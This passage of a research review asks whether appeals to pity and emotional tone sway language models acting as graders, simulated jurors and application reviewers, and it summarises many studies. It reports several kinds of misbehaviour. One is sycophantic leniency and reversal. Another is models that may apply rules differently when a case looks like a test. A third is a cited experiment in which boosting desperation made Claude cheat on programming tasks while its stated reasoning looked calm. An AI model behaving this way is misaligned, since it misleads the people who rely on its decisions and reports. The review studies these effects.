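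|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 23 | +2.34% | +2.2% |
| Consistency | 22 | +3.55% | +3.2% |
| Identity | 20 | +2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | 18 | +2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | 16 | +1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | 11 | +1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | 7 | +0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues count each rise in score as a successful attack and average only the successes, which gives an average rise of 0.89% for pity. This method makes any sentence look persuasive, even one with no real effect. If such a sentence happened to raise the score slightly in half the comparisons and lower it slightly in the other half, the average of the rises would still be positive. With pity, the score fell in the other 17 comparisons, by 1.8% on average, so the overall effect was a loss of about 1%.

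These changes are small. GPT-4o's largest drop with a plea for pity was 3.8%, from an average score of 2.92 to 2.81 on one collection. A drop of that size would matter mainly to students near a grade boundary.

In the other ten models, pity raised the score in 33 of 60 comparisons. Across all 14, it raised the score in 40 of 84, with an average change of about −0.15%. Scores rose in 21 of 24 comparisons for Meta's Llama models, but in only 9 of 24 for OpenAI's models and 10 of 36 for Qwen. The smallest Llama model accounts for more than half of that family's total increase, and it was easily swayed in general. A claim of expert approval raised the average score it gave on one collection by 53%.

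The researchers compared each persuasive version with the bare solution and not with a neutral text, so these changes are not decision drifts.

### Pity and the admission of flaws

The pity and reciprocity sentences both mention the writer's effort, but they had opposite results. The most likely explanation is that all five pity sentences also concede that the solution may have weaknesses. A grader could reasonably treat this concession as evidence about the work, and in this experiment it was true. The reciprocity sentences mostly describe the solution as clear, logical or well organised. This praise directly addressed the grading prompt, which asked the models to consider clarity and completeness as well as correctness.

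The experiment may therefore have compared criticising one's own work with praising it. Testing a plea that concedes nothing and a concession without a plea would help to separate the explanations. The pity sentences were also mild. They mostly stressed sincere effort, and none described an illness, a bereavement or another specific misfortune, so the result may not apply to pleas that do.

Research on models that judge answers about images also suggests that support for the answer matters more than rhetoric. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary, plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

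Hwang and colleagues also tested rankings by having the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 choose between two solutions to each of 100 questions. Without persuasion, solution A won 36.0% of the time, solution B won 41.0%, and the rest were ties. Adding a plea for pity to solution A lowered its share of wins to 35.5%. The model judged each pair in both orders, so this is a difference of one judgment in 200. B's share rose more, to 45.0%, as ties became less common. If the plea had any effect, it mainly turned ties into losses for A. An appeal to reciprocity raised A's share to 40.5%.

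### Warnings, strictness and reasoning

In the first of two tests of the grading prompt, the researchers told the same Qwen model to ignore attempts at persuasion and mark only the quality of the solution. This instruction reduced the effects of appeals to pity and consistency, but not those of appeals to reciprocity or identity. The plea for pity had raised this model's scores on those problems by only 0.3%, so there was little effect to reduce.

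In the second test, the researchers asked the model to reason step by step before giving a score. This tended to make persuasion more effective, because the model often repeated the persuasive language in its justification. Reasoning first therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will resist persuasion, but the test used one older model and one collection of problems, so it can't show how current models would behave.

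Instructions from the institution can change marks far more than these pleas did. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compared models with human graders on a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best setup had an average error of 1.64 marks out of 35, smaller than the average gap of 2.61 marks between two human graders. But with a short preamble instructing the models to be strict, 14 of 17 open models had average errors of at least eight marks or stopped grading altogether. On a second exam, from a machine learning course, the preamble made ten models less accurate but improved seven that had been marking too generously.

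*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that ends the exam without giving a grade if a student writes that they are panicking, crying or unable to continue, so the distress cannot raise or lower the mark. The system then alerts a teaching assistant and allows a new attempt.

### Emotional tone and current models

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* included a test of emotional tone on models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It used 150 questions, each with two answers that reached the right result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. The models chose between the two original answers, and again with one of them rewritten by GPT-4 Turbo in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone.

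Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone made it less likely to win, and this affected the 2026 models at least as much as the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. It also affected typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. A typical one chose the better answer 99% of the time before the rewrite and 42% afterwards.

This is only indirect evidence about pity, because a sad tone is not a plea for mercy. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, and one answer was better than the other because it was clearer. Some rewrites changed almost every model's verdict and others almost none, which could mean that GPT-4 Turbo had made particular answers worse. Human judgments of the same rewrites would help show whether the models were biased or were responding to a real loss of quality.

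### Kindness requested in an earlier conversation

The best evidence that recent models can become lenient comes from *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), which studied assistants that keep notes about a user between conversations. In the first conversation, the user described a painful event, such as losing a job or a pet, and asked for kindness rather than advice. The user also mentioned a hobby, such as cooking, in which criticism hurt. The model could save a note about this, which the researchers then loaded into a new conversation where the model assessed the user's work.

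With these notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29.3% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22.0% (h = 0.17). It also preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21% (h = 0.72). All five Claude models in the study favoured the weaker poem more often, by 26 to 35 percentage points, and four missed significantly more maths errors. Only Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 gave flawed solutions to olympiad problems higher grades with the notes, by 0.18 and 0.11 respectively on a scale from 0 to 3.

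The larger effect on poems fits the earlier experiments, where sympathy mattered more when the standard was loose. The standard is looser for poems because almost any poem has something to praise, whereas a maths solution can be marked on whether it contains an error.

It is less clear that pity caused the leniency. The user had asked for gentle treatment, and about 48% of the notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work. The models may simply have followed that request where it did not apply. Testing a version in which the user described the same loss without asking for gentle treatment would help settle this.

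A second set of conversations supports the idea that the request matters more than the misfortune. These users also described a setback, such as a failed exam, but it had happened because earlier feedback missed errors, and they wanted criticism. The models' notes then made their judgments too harsh. Sonnet 5 claimed to find flaws in 64.5% of sound arguments, whereas without notes no model had done so in more than 4%.

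This kind of leniency requires the grader to have a record of earlier conversations with the person. A tutoring assistant that also marks coursework might have one, but a model given a single anonymous script would not.

### Hardship in applications

Applicants for university places, jobs and aid often disclose hardship as a fact about themselves, and the rules may allow it to count. If the rules do allow it, a higher score is not necessarily an error.

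Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, had four small open models decide whether to admit invented applicants to 60 American colleges. One, a Llama model, initially rejected nearly everyone. Among applicants with the same level of academic performance, the other three favoured those who qualified for an application fee waiver, a sign of low income, and those who would be the first in their family to attend college. When the prompt did not state the college's exact acceptance rate, a fee waiver multiplied the odds of admission by 1.9 to 5.9.

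Asking for a short explanation changed many of the decisions. It generally reduced the average advantage of a fee waiver or first-generation status, but some explanations cited an applicant's background as a reason to admit them despite weak results. The applicants in this study made no pleas, since a fee waiver is an entry on a form. Many colleges also want their staff to consider an applicant's circumstances, so the preference may partly reflect what colleges intend.

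*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) gives a practical example in which hardship is relevant. An undergraduate research programme used a model to score statements from about 1,200 applicants. Its rubric included resilience, which covered how applicants had reflected on a challenge and what they had done about it. A story of illness could properly earn points, but only for how the applicant responded to it.

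Medical schools may also ask about hardship directly. *Free text adversity statements as part of a contextualised admissions process* analysed applicants' accounts of illness, bereavement, divorce and other difficulties. It concluded that without these statements, the existing admissions process would have missed many of these difficulties and their effect on academic performance.

Disclosing a disability can also harm a job applicant. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) presented models with job candidates who had identical qualifications and backgrounds. The models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability. Stating a disability is not a plea for sympathy, but the result shows that models do not always favour people who report a difficulty.

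Requests for charity are closer to pleas. For *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote requests for help with rent, medical bills and education, modelled on real crowdfunding campaigns. Lukk varied the stated cause of the need and kept the opening and closing of each request the same. Fourteen models rated and ranked the requests and divided $10,000 among groups of applicants.

Applicants whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff after weak sales, received $469 more on average than those whose trouble came from their own choice. Applicants whose trouble had a stigmatised cause, such as drinking, received $795 more if they had taken steps to change, though the 95% interval runs from $355 to $1,234. The gaps between racial groups averaged $121 at most.

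The models' decisions therefore depended strongly on why someone was in need, much as surveys find people's do. Large models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 followed the human pattern most closely. This may not reflect pity, since a donor might reasonably expect rent money to do more lasting good for someone in treatment. The researcher also had no human decisions on the same requests, so the size of the effect can't be compared between models and people.

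*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether emotion unrelated to the applicant can affect such decisions. The researchers induced sadness in models and then presented neutral descriptions of people in financial trouble, such as a patient who could not afford home oxygen. Many models recommended more public assistance than they did without the induced sadness, as people had in earlier experiments. Because the sadness carried no information about the patient's need, this is better evidence of an irrelevant emotional influence than the charity results. However, the models answered a general question about whether assistance should rise or fall and had no eligibility rule to apply.

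### What human markers and reviewers do

None of these studies gave human graders the same pleas as the models. The available research on people covers related questions and does not suggest that signs of hardship reliably lead to leniency.

Tes' *Teachers’ ‘unconscious bias’ skews marking, study finds* (2022) reports a University of Sussex experiment in which 416 teachers marked poorer pupils more harshly than richer ones, with a gap of 4.4 percentage points. Nghiem and colleagues found the opposite preference in models, but marking work is a different task from choosing whom to admit. A teacher may expect weaker work from a poorer pupil, while an admissions officer may give the same pupil credit for overcoming obstacles.

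In scientific peer review, authors can answer criticism before the final decision, which gives them a chance to plead. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) studied these replies at a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers were more likely to raise their scores after clarifications backed by evidence than after vague or generic defences, though the initial scores also strongly predicted the changes. The study did not isolate appeals to pity, but its result fits the idea that a reply helps most when it gives the reviewer a reason to think better of the work.

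Research funding provides the closest human comparison for hardship statements. Australia's main funder of health research tells reviewers to make allowances for career interruptions such as illness or caring for children. Barnett, Page and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-research*, surveyed 246 researchers about this system. Each respondent read one of four scenarios in which a researcher had lost six months of work and said how much time they would claim in an application. The scenarios differed only in the reason for the lost time. Respondents claimed less for severe depression than for caring responsibilities. They also allowed less time when an applicant withheld medical details.

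Hardship is relevant under this funder's rules, so reviewers may err by giving it too little weight. Many applicants expect them to. In the random sample, 13% had medical or social circumstances that they would leave out of an application, and one respondent feared that reviewers would take a medical condition to mean the applicant couldn't do the project. Hwang and colleagues' pity sentences carry a similar risk. They include an admission of flaws, so the reader may treat the request for understanding as evidence of weakness.

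## What happens when a model has discretion or plays a juror?

A defendant's plea to a jury, like a student's appeal to a grader for understanding, may include a damaging admission. Jurors also have far more discretion than a lender who compares 672 with 680, because they decide whom to believe and sometimes whether a killing was murder, manslaughter or self-defence. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 language models as jurors using JuryBench, a collection of 500 invented American criminal cases. An emotional statement by the defendant made verdicts harsher on average in 15 of the models.

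### The cases and the jurors

Wu had GPT-5.4 write the cases, which cover about 400 possible charges and leave real doubt about guilt. A practising lawyer spent two weeks reviewing them and flagged 67 for rewriting. Each case has two alternative defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it. In a statement of about 15 sentences, each defendant may ask for sympathy, justify the conduct, express remorse or combine these.

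GPT-5.4 also created 12 juror profiles, with political leanings spread evenly from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). Each model played one juror and chose either "not guilty" or one of the charges listed for the case. It decided every case with and without the statement, and the jurors never deliberated.

To compare verdicts, Wu had an expert rate every charge for severity from 0 to 15. An acquittal scores 0, anything above 5 is a felony, and 15 is for the most serious crimes. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although 500 cases with 960 decisions each would make 480,000.

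The cases left room for discretion. On average, the most common verdict in each case accounted for only 64.5% of the decisions, and just three cases produced the same verdict every time.

### Lighter and heavier verdicts

Depending on the model, 68% to 86% of verdicts were the same with and without the statement. The table shows eight of the models. A negative number in the last column means the statement made verdicts lighter on average.

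| Model | Lighter with statement | Unchanged | Heavier with statement | Average change in severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 79.7% | 5.3% | −0.55 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 14.1% | 76.8% | 9.1% | −0.33 |
| Grok 4.3 | 18.7% | 69.1% | 12.2% | −0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 85.5% | 7.0% | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 82.2% | 9.0% | +0.11 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.9% | 67.8% | 16.3% | +0.14 |
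| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 78.5% | 13.7% | +0.39 |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 69.9% | 18.9% | +0.59 |

Across all 20 models, the statement made 11.7% of verdicts lighter and 12.3% heavier, so the overall effect was close to zero even though about a quarter of verdicts changed. The models differed widely, sometimes within one company. Gemini 3 Flash was the most responsive to the defendant, while Gemini 3.1 Pro barely moved. All three Claude models became harsher.

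Wu likens the unchanged verdicts to how human jurors often form a view early in a trial and keep it. But the models decided the two versions separately, so a model that read the statement had no earlier verdict to keep. Its unchanged verdicts are therefore not evidence of such inertia.

### Emotional force, remorse and background fit

The lawyer also rated each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional force and for remorse. Wu added a measure of background fit, calculated by multiplying the juror's political score by a score for how much the defendant's background would appeal to conservatives or liberals. For a defendant at +4, the fit is +12 with a juror at +3 and −12 with a juror at −3.

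For each model, Wu estimated how these factors predicted the effect of the statement:

reduction in severity = constant + β1 × emotional force + β2 × remorse + β3 × background fit

The three factors are on a common scale, so a larger β means a stronger association. Background fit had the most consistent association. It predicted a greater reduction in severity in a large majority of the models, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. The association was strongest in GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. One juror played by GPT-5 Mini wrote, "As a mother I feel deep compassion", and found the defendant's fear for her baby credible. Research on human juries has also found that similarity between jury and defendant matters.

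Emotional force was less strongly and less consistently associated with verdicts. It predicted lighter verdicts in a small majority of models, most clearly in Gemini 3 Flash, but heavier ones in some others, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Remorse predicted lighter verdicts in the DeepSeek and Gemini models and a few others, and heavier ones in Grok 4.3 and some GPT models. It had no clear effect in half the models.

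A second analysis allowed the effect of each factor to depend on the others. In eight models, statements that were both emotional and remorseful led to significantly lighter verdicts than the separate effects of emotion and remorse would predict. In most of those eight, either quality alone tended to make the verdict heavier. Wu also suggests that the combination works best when juror and defendant are well matched, but this three-way effect was not statistically significant in any of the 20 models.

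### Defences, admissions and chance

These results concern the defendant's whole speech, which contains more than an appeal to pity. In one case, a woman has killed her partner with a kitchen knife during a fight. She tells the jury that she feared for her child and is sorry beyond words. She also says that he came at her with a bottle, which supports self-defence but is missing from the printed summary of the evidence. A juror who then chooses a lesser charge may have responded to her fear or to her account of his attack.

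Another defendant, charged with helping to conceal a murder weapon, explained that she wanted to protect her family from retaliation. Gemini 3 Flash, playing a juror, convicted her when her statement was left out and acquitted her when it was included. The acquittal may reflect sympathy, but it may also be a reasonable application of the law on threats.

Heavier verdicts are just as ambiguous. In a bribery case, a Claude Haiku 4.5 juror acquitted the defendant without the statement but convicted him when it was included. The juror cited "his own admission", which is a legitimate reason to convict.

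The instructions also differed between the two versions. In the version with the statement, Wu told jurors to "especially consider the speech" and said that it might affect their view of the defendant's credibility, remorse and intent. The other version left out these lines. Wu also did not test a neutral speech of similar length, so the results do not measure decision drift.

Some of the changed verdicts are probably due to chance, because Wu used a setting that reduces randomness without eliminating it. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) found that even at the strictest setting, leading models sometimes gave different answers to identical questions.

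*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of how often verdicts change by chance. Suttle and Lillis repeatedly gave models difficult legal cases without any arguments, and the models returned their usual answer 71% to 97% of the time. If a model gives its usual answer to a case 90% of the time, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In JuryBench, 24% of verdicts changed on average, so chance could account for much of those changes.

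But chance should produce as many lighter verdicts as heavier ones, so it does not explain why Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts became lighter nearly three times as often as heavier in more than 10,000 comparisons, or why Qwen3 leaned clearly the other way. GPT-5.5's almost even split could easily be chance.

Wu also gave 25 of the cases to 12 Americans with no legal training. The statement raised the average severity of their verdicts by 0.29, with 13% of verdicts becoming lighter and 17% heavier. On the same cases, 16 of the 20 models also became harsher, and the average change ranged from −0.50 in Gemini 3 Flash to +0.92 in Qwen3. The human result falls near the middle of that range. The human participants tended to give lighter verdicts when the statement was more emotional and heavier ones when it was more remorseful.

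This comparison of people and models on the same appeals is rare but small. The people also gave a verdict before reading the statement, then reconsidered their verdict afterward. Some may have kept their first answer to be consistent, a pressure that did not apply to the models.

### Judging a case and imitating a juror

A model judge's task is to reach the right decision under the rule, while a model playing a juror has to reach the decision that juror would reach. If real jurors are more lenient towards people like themselves, an accurate simulation will be too, even though the same leniency would be a mistake in a model judge.

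JuryBench can't separate the two, because every model had a juror's persona. The profiles also gave strong hints about how to decide. One printed example describes a liberal law firm assistant who is "likely to emphasize defendant rights", and the prompt told each juror that their background might affect the decision. Across the models, liberal jurors gave lighter verdicts than conservative ones. That matches some research on real jurors, but the hints in the profiles could also explain it. The result for background fit has the same weakness.

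*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) found that models simulating people reproduced status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the existing option, with very little prompting. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) varied how strongly models were told to behave like people, and one version explicitly asked them to act as a human prone to cognitive biases. It cites earlier work suggesting that models may otherwise behave more rationally than people. A model asked to play a juror might therefore show a bias that it would not show as a judge.

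Models do not always imitate people successfully, however. GPT-4o kept following precedent in the war-crimes appeal even when Posner and Saran asked it to predict what human judges would do. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reviews broader criticisms of using models as substitutes for people. Small changes in wording can substantially alter a model's answers. Models also tend to vary less than people do and to exaggerate majority views, so simulated jurors may disagree less than real ones would.

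This matters because Wu intends lawyers to use the models to rehearse a case and revise the defendant's statement. A lawyer who tested drafts on Gemini 3 Flash would probably add emotion, while one who used Claude Haiku 4.5 would probably remove it. Neither could know which result to trust without a much larger comparison with real jurors.

A persona can also affect tasks that don't involve imitation. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that demographic personas unrelated to the task reduced the performance of AI agents by up to 26.2%. Telling a model judge to act as a particular kind of person may therefore change its decisions as well as its tone. An institution could check this by running the same cases with and without the persona.

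### Identity and poverty in Chinese sentencing

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) had models play a judge with no personal history. They produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or the level of the court. The details fell into 65 categories, and the researchers excluded cases in which a detail was legally relevant. They tested 16 models, most of them small or medium-sized and all released between January 2024 and January 2025.

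The models had to choose a sentence in months. The prompt told them to ignore their identity as an AI and to assume that any sentencing factor the case did not mention, such as remorse, was absent. The study therefore tests extralegal factors such as identity and court procedure, and no defendant appeals for sympathy.

With randomness at its lowest setting, changing a detail altered the sentence in 7.5% to 58.8% of documents, depending on the model, with a median of 17.3%. Some of these changes may again be due to chance, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether each detail pushed sentences consistently in one direction. Depending on the model, between 12 and 39 of the 65 categories had a significant effect, whereas chance alone would usually produce fewer than ten. The number was too high for chance to explain in 14 of the 15 models tested at this setting.

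The individual effects were mostly modest. In Microsoft's Phi 4, for example, sentences were about 7% longer when a high court heard the case instead of a basic-level court. The direction of an effect could also differ between models. Hu and colleagues write that models generally treated women more leniently, as some earlier research found human judges do, but their detailed results show longer sentences for women in at least six models.

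The detail closest to a hardship story is a statement that the defendant has no savings. Seven models, including GLM 4 and Phi 4, gave this defendant a sentence about 5% to 12% shorter than they gave a defendant with savings of a million yuan. Another model, LFM 7B, gave the defendant without savings a sentence about 8% longer.

The shorter sentences could reflect pity for the poor defendant or hostility towards the rich one. Pity is a doubtful explanation, though, because five of the same seven models also gave shorter sentences when the victim was penniless, and pity for the victim should have made those sentences longer.

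These effects are small compared with the models' errors, since their sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average. Models that came closer to the real sentences also tended to show more biases, which Hu and colleagues attribute to learning from biased judgments. If they are right, training a model to predict judges' decisions will also teach it to repeat the judges' mistakes. But the more erratic models also showed fewer significant biases, perhaps because random variation hid them, so part of the pattern may be a statistical artifact.

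### The skill of the advocate

Suttle and Lillis studied the influence of the quality of a party's arguments, which a judge should not ignore completely. They chose 15 appeals in which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Another set of models, in 20 configurations, then decided the cases after reading one argument from each side.

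The advocates were assigned to the parties at random. If the arguments made no difference, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. For any two advocates, the researchers measured how far the results departed from this:

persuadability = difference between the two advocates' numbers of wins ÷ (2 × number of contests)

A value of 0 means the advocates won equally often, and 0.5 means one always won. Across all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate won roughly 58% to 70% of the time. In the most uneven pairings, the figure ranged from 63% to more than 90%. Even a 60% win rate matters to the parties, because the same party would win 60% of the time with the stronger advocate and 40% with the weaker one.

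A judge should respond to a better legal argument, so part of this is desirable, and none of it is evidence of sympathy. To test whether content mattered, the researchers had two of the advocates compete against themselves and gave one version a summary of the arguments from the real case. The version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but its win rate ranged only from 51% to 68%.

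The models also seemed to respond to qualities that experts did not value. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them. Both graduates and the model judges rated GPT-5.1 highest, but only the model judges ranked GPT-4o last. Style may have contributed to this difference, but the study does not identify which features were responsible.

A model can have a low persuadability score without exercising independent judgement. GPT-5 Nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores, yet it changed its decision in 58% of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, compared with 11% to 38% for the other configurations. It was probably bad at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

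The researchers also gave the models an argument only for the side they had decided against when they saw no arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning allowance, changed its decision 11% of the time when it read the argument as part of a fresh case and 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to its earlier decision. All the Claude configurations changed their decisions more often when the argument came as a reply, while GPT-5.1 did so slightly less often.

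Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that can come from training models to be helpful. An applicant who protests a refusal is in a similar position to the user in that second test. The replies in the experiment were legal arguments, so it is unknown whether a plea for pity would work as well.

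## Why would a model respond to sympathy differently from a person?

Psychologists have two main accounts of how sympathy changes a person's judgement, and Wistrich and colleagues used both to explain why judges might be swayed. The first is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge by what they like or dislike. Maroney thought the experiments on judges had tested this heuristic. Rachlinski recalls a hearing from early in his career as a lawyer, when the judge asked only whether his client was basically an 80-year-old widow and granted the motion when told she was.

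In the second account, motivated reasoning, a person does work through the legal or factual question, but tries to reach the answer they want. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer.

In an experiment by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon, people judged whether a message on an internet bulletin board was more like a newspaper article, which could be libellous, or a telephone call, which could not. Their answers shifted in favour of a likeable plaintiff and against an odious one. The shift carried over to an unrelated case that raised the same question, so people had changed their view of the law and not just made an exception for someone they liked.

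Motivated reasoning predicts larger effects in close cases because they offer more ways to justify a favorable decision. A loan officer who wants to help the applicant with a credit score of 672 cannot plausibly argue that 672 meets a minimum of 680, so the wish to help does not change the decision. A university officer who wants to help a student who has completed 40% of an assignment can argue that this is "substantial progress" and decide in the student's favor.

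The affect heuristic predicts something different. People who decide by feeling alone have no reason to check how close a case is, though they may rely on feeling more when the choice is complex or when they are tired or hurried. More time should therefore weaken the effect of sympathy. In the longer experiments on judges, more time did not reliably weaken it, which fits motivated reasoning somewhat better.

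Both accounts begin with a feeling or a wish, which a model may not have, but a prompt can give a model a side to favour. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer had two models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one party. Another model then scored one set of summaries for bias on a scale from 0 to 10, based on what they left out. The lawyers' summaries scored about half a point higher than the judges', and the prosecutors' only 0.15 points higher. The prompts told the lawyers to support their client and rebut the other side, so their omissions were largely a result of following instructions. A model judge has no client to support, so any leaning towards an applicant would have to come from something else.

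### Instructions and approval

Models may resist hardship stories because developers train them to follow instructions, and often to rank the instructions of whoever runs the system above other text in the prompt. If so, a story should have more influence when the prompt has no rules against it, and models that follow this ranking more strictly should resist it better.

Chun and Elkins found only weak support for the first prediction, since removing the rules and labels raised the drift slightly but within the range of chance. In their tests, a version of Qwen3 8B without instruction training failed to give a usable answer 68.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the trained models. Instruction training is therefore necessary for the task, but this model's drift was too uncertain to show whether the training also protects against pity.

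Their test with a direct order to approve seems to count against the second prediction. Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored the order almost completely, while DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B approved every case, yet hardship stories had about equally little effect on all three. However, the order came before the rules, where a model could reasonably take it as coming from the institution, so obeying it might also be putting the institution's instructions first. Placing the same order in the applicant's letter would be a better test.

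Another, simpler explanation does not depend on ranking instructions. A hardship story is not an instruction and does not change the credit score, so a model that compares the two numbers correctly will reach the right answer whether or not the story influences it.

Training on human approval should make a model more responsive to sympathy. Developers commonly have people, or models in their place, compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. Because people often prefer agreement and warmth, this can make a model sycophantic. Chun and Elkins call their result a paradox because they expected such training to make models receptive to emotional stories. They found no clear difference between training methods. Average drift ranged from −1.5 points for the open models to +0.9 for the Chinese ones, and every interval included zero. But each group had only one to three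 models, and they could not tell which stage of training mattered.

The paradox may disappear once we distinguish the user from the person being judged. In the loan case, the user is the lender, and the applicant's story is a document in the file. A model trained to please its user has little reason to please the applicant. If approval training explains the difference, models should be more lenient when the person being judged is also the user, and other studies fit this prediction. The Claude models in *The Memory Trap* became lenient towards a user who had asked for kindness, and those tested by Suttle and Lillis gave way more often when an argument came as a reply to their own decision. Neither study isolated the effect of pity. Giving a model the same hardship story once in a file and once in the applicant's own messages would test the explanation directly.

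### A plea as information

A plea can also change a decision because of what it suggests about the person or their work. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct, and students add an apology to 10% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 6 correct solutions and 12 wrong ones include an apology. A grader who sees only the apology should lower their estimate of the chance that the solution is correct from 60% to 33%, even if they feel nothing for the student.

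If this account is right, pleas should lower marks, as they often did in the study by Hwang and colleagues, where every pity sentence admitted possible flaws. The effect should also shrink when the grader can check the work, because the admission then adds no information. The results for two sizes of Qwen 2.5 do not fit this second prediction well. The larger model, which should be better at checking mathematics, gave lower average scores with a plea on all six collections of problems, while the smaller one gave higher scores on five of the six. The larger model may have been better at detecting the admission, but two models are too few to tell.

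When models make moral judgements, the same kind of language can count in a person's favour. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 disputed situations from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They added an emotion to each, as in "Feeling remorse, I am buying a purebred puppy", and had seven models rate the behaviour from 1 to 7. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings, with compassion having the largest effect. Negative emotions generally lowered them, but remorse raised them. They suggest that models learned these associations from human writing, in which remorse often earns forgiveness.

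The size of the effect varied greatly between models. Qwen-3-8B's ratings moved by +1.21 points for positive emotions and −1.15 for negative ones, while GPT-5.1's moved by +0.12 and −0.24. A second set of cases compared reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner on an anniversary versus after cheating on him. Adding the same emotion to both sometimes made a model rate the unreasonable claims higher. This happened in up to 20% of groups for the most susceptible model and in 3% to 4% for GPT-5.1. A stronger model may therefore be less easily swayed, even without a numerical rule to follow.

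Some of these shifts may be reasonable, because one of the templates began "Out of [emotion]", which gives the person's motive, and a motive can matter morally. The comparison with people is also limited, since it relies on four people who rated 100 of the situations. On average, both positive and negative emotions slightly raised their ratings. Each person saw all three versions of a situation, so they may have noticed what had changed and tried to be consistent.

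### Suspicion of a test

A model might also be strict because the case looks like a test of impartiality. Invented files can be unusually neat, and a passage about a botanical garden is clearly out of place in a mortgage application. If a model applies the rules more carefully when a case looks like a test, it will refuse the 672 applicant with or without the story. Drift would then be zero in the experiment but could be higher in real use.

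Suspicion could also make a model more lenient if it infers that researchers are testing its kindness, particularly when the prompt describes distress and states no rule. If this explanation is right, decisions will change with how artificial a case looks, but not always in the same direction.

Chun and Elkins did not examine test awareness, and their other checks do not rule it out. Relabelling the story removed one hint about the purpose of the experiment, but the rest of the file still looked invented. Test awareness remains a plausible explanation, with no direct evidence for or against it in decisions involving sympathy appeals. A study could check this by giving models the same facts in a tidy template and in realistic paperwork, then comparing how far their decisions drift.

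### Written reasoning and hidden causes

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may help in choosing between these explanations. Chun and Elkins found that whenever the file contained a hardship story, DeepSeek R1 mentioned it in its reasoning and explicitly rejected it as irrelevant before applying the rules. The reasoning was only slightly longer with a story (1,938 words on average) than with neutral text (1,771). The researchers conclude that the model processed the story and dismissed it, but they call this "process evidence" rather than an identification of the mechanism.

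That caution is justified because the standard prompt told models to ignore the story and to list what they had ignored. An obedient model would therefore write that it had ignored the story, whatever had determined its decision. In the grading study by Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, persuasion tended to be more effective when models reasoned before grading.

*Sparks of Rationality* found that reasoning made models' choices more consistent but could also strengthen the effect of an induced emotion. For example, a model prompted to feel fear could reason that a frightened person would avoid a gamble, and then avoid it.

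These findings are compatible if the effect of reasoning depends on what the model can use as a reason. In the loan case, the rule supplies a number, and each step of the reasoning leads back to it. When the model gives a mark out of five, it can use the writer's effort to justify the mark, and when it is instructed to feel afraid, it can treat the instruction itself as a reason. Similarly, people can use careful thought to justify a conclusion they want as well as to correct it.

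Even a careful written argument may omit the real cause of a model's decision, because the model generates the argument as text and need not include every influence on its calculations. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers artificially strengthened activity linked to desperation inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it worked on impossible programming tasks. The model cheated more often, sometimes with reasoning that looked calm and methodical. A model judge could likewise call a sad story irrelevant and then, partly because of the story, decide that completing 40% of an assignment is substantial progress. Comparing the judge's decisions with and without the story would reveal this influence.

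### Altering emotion representations

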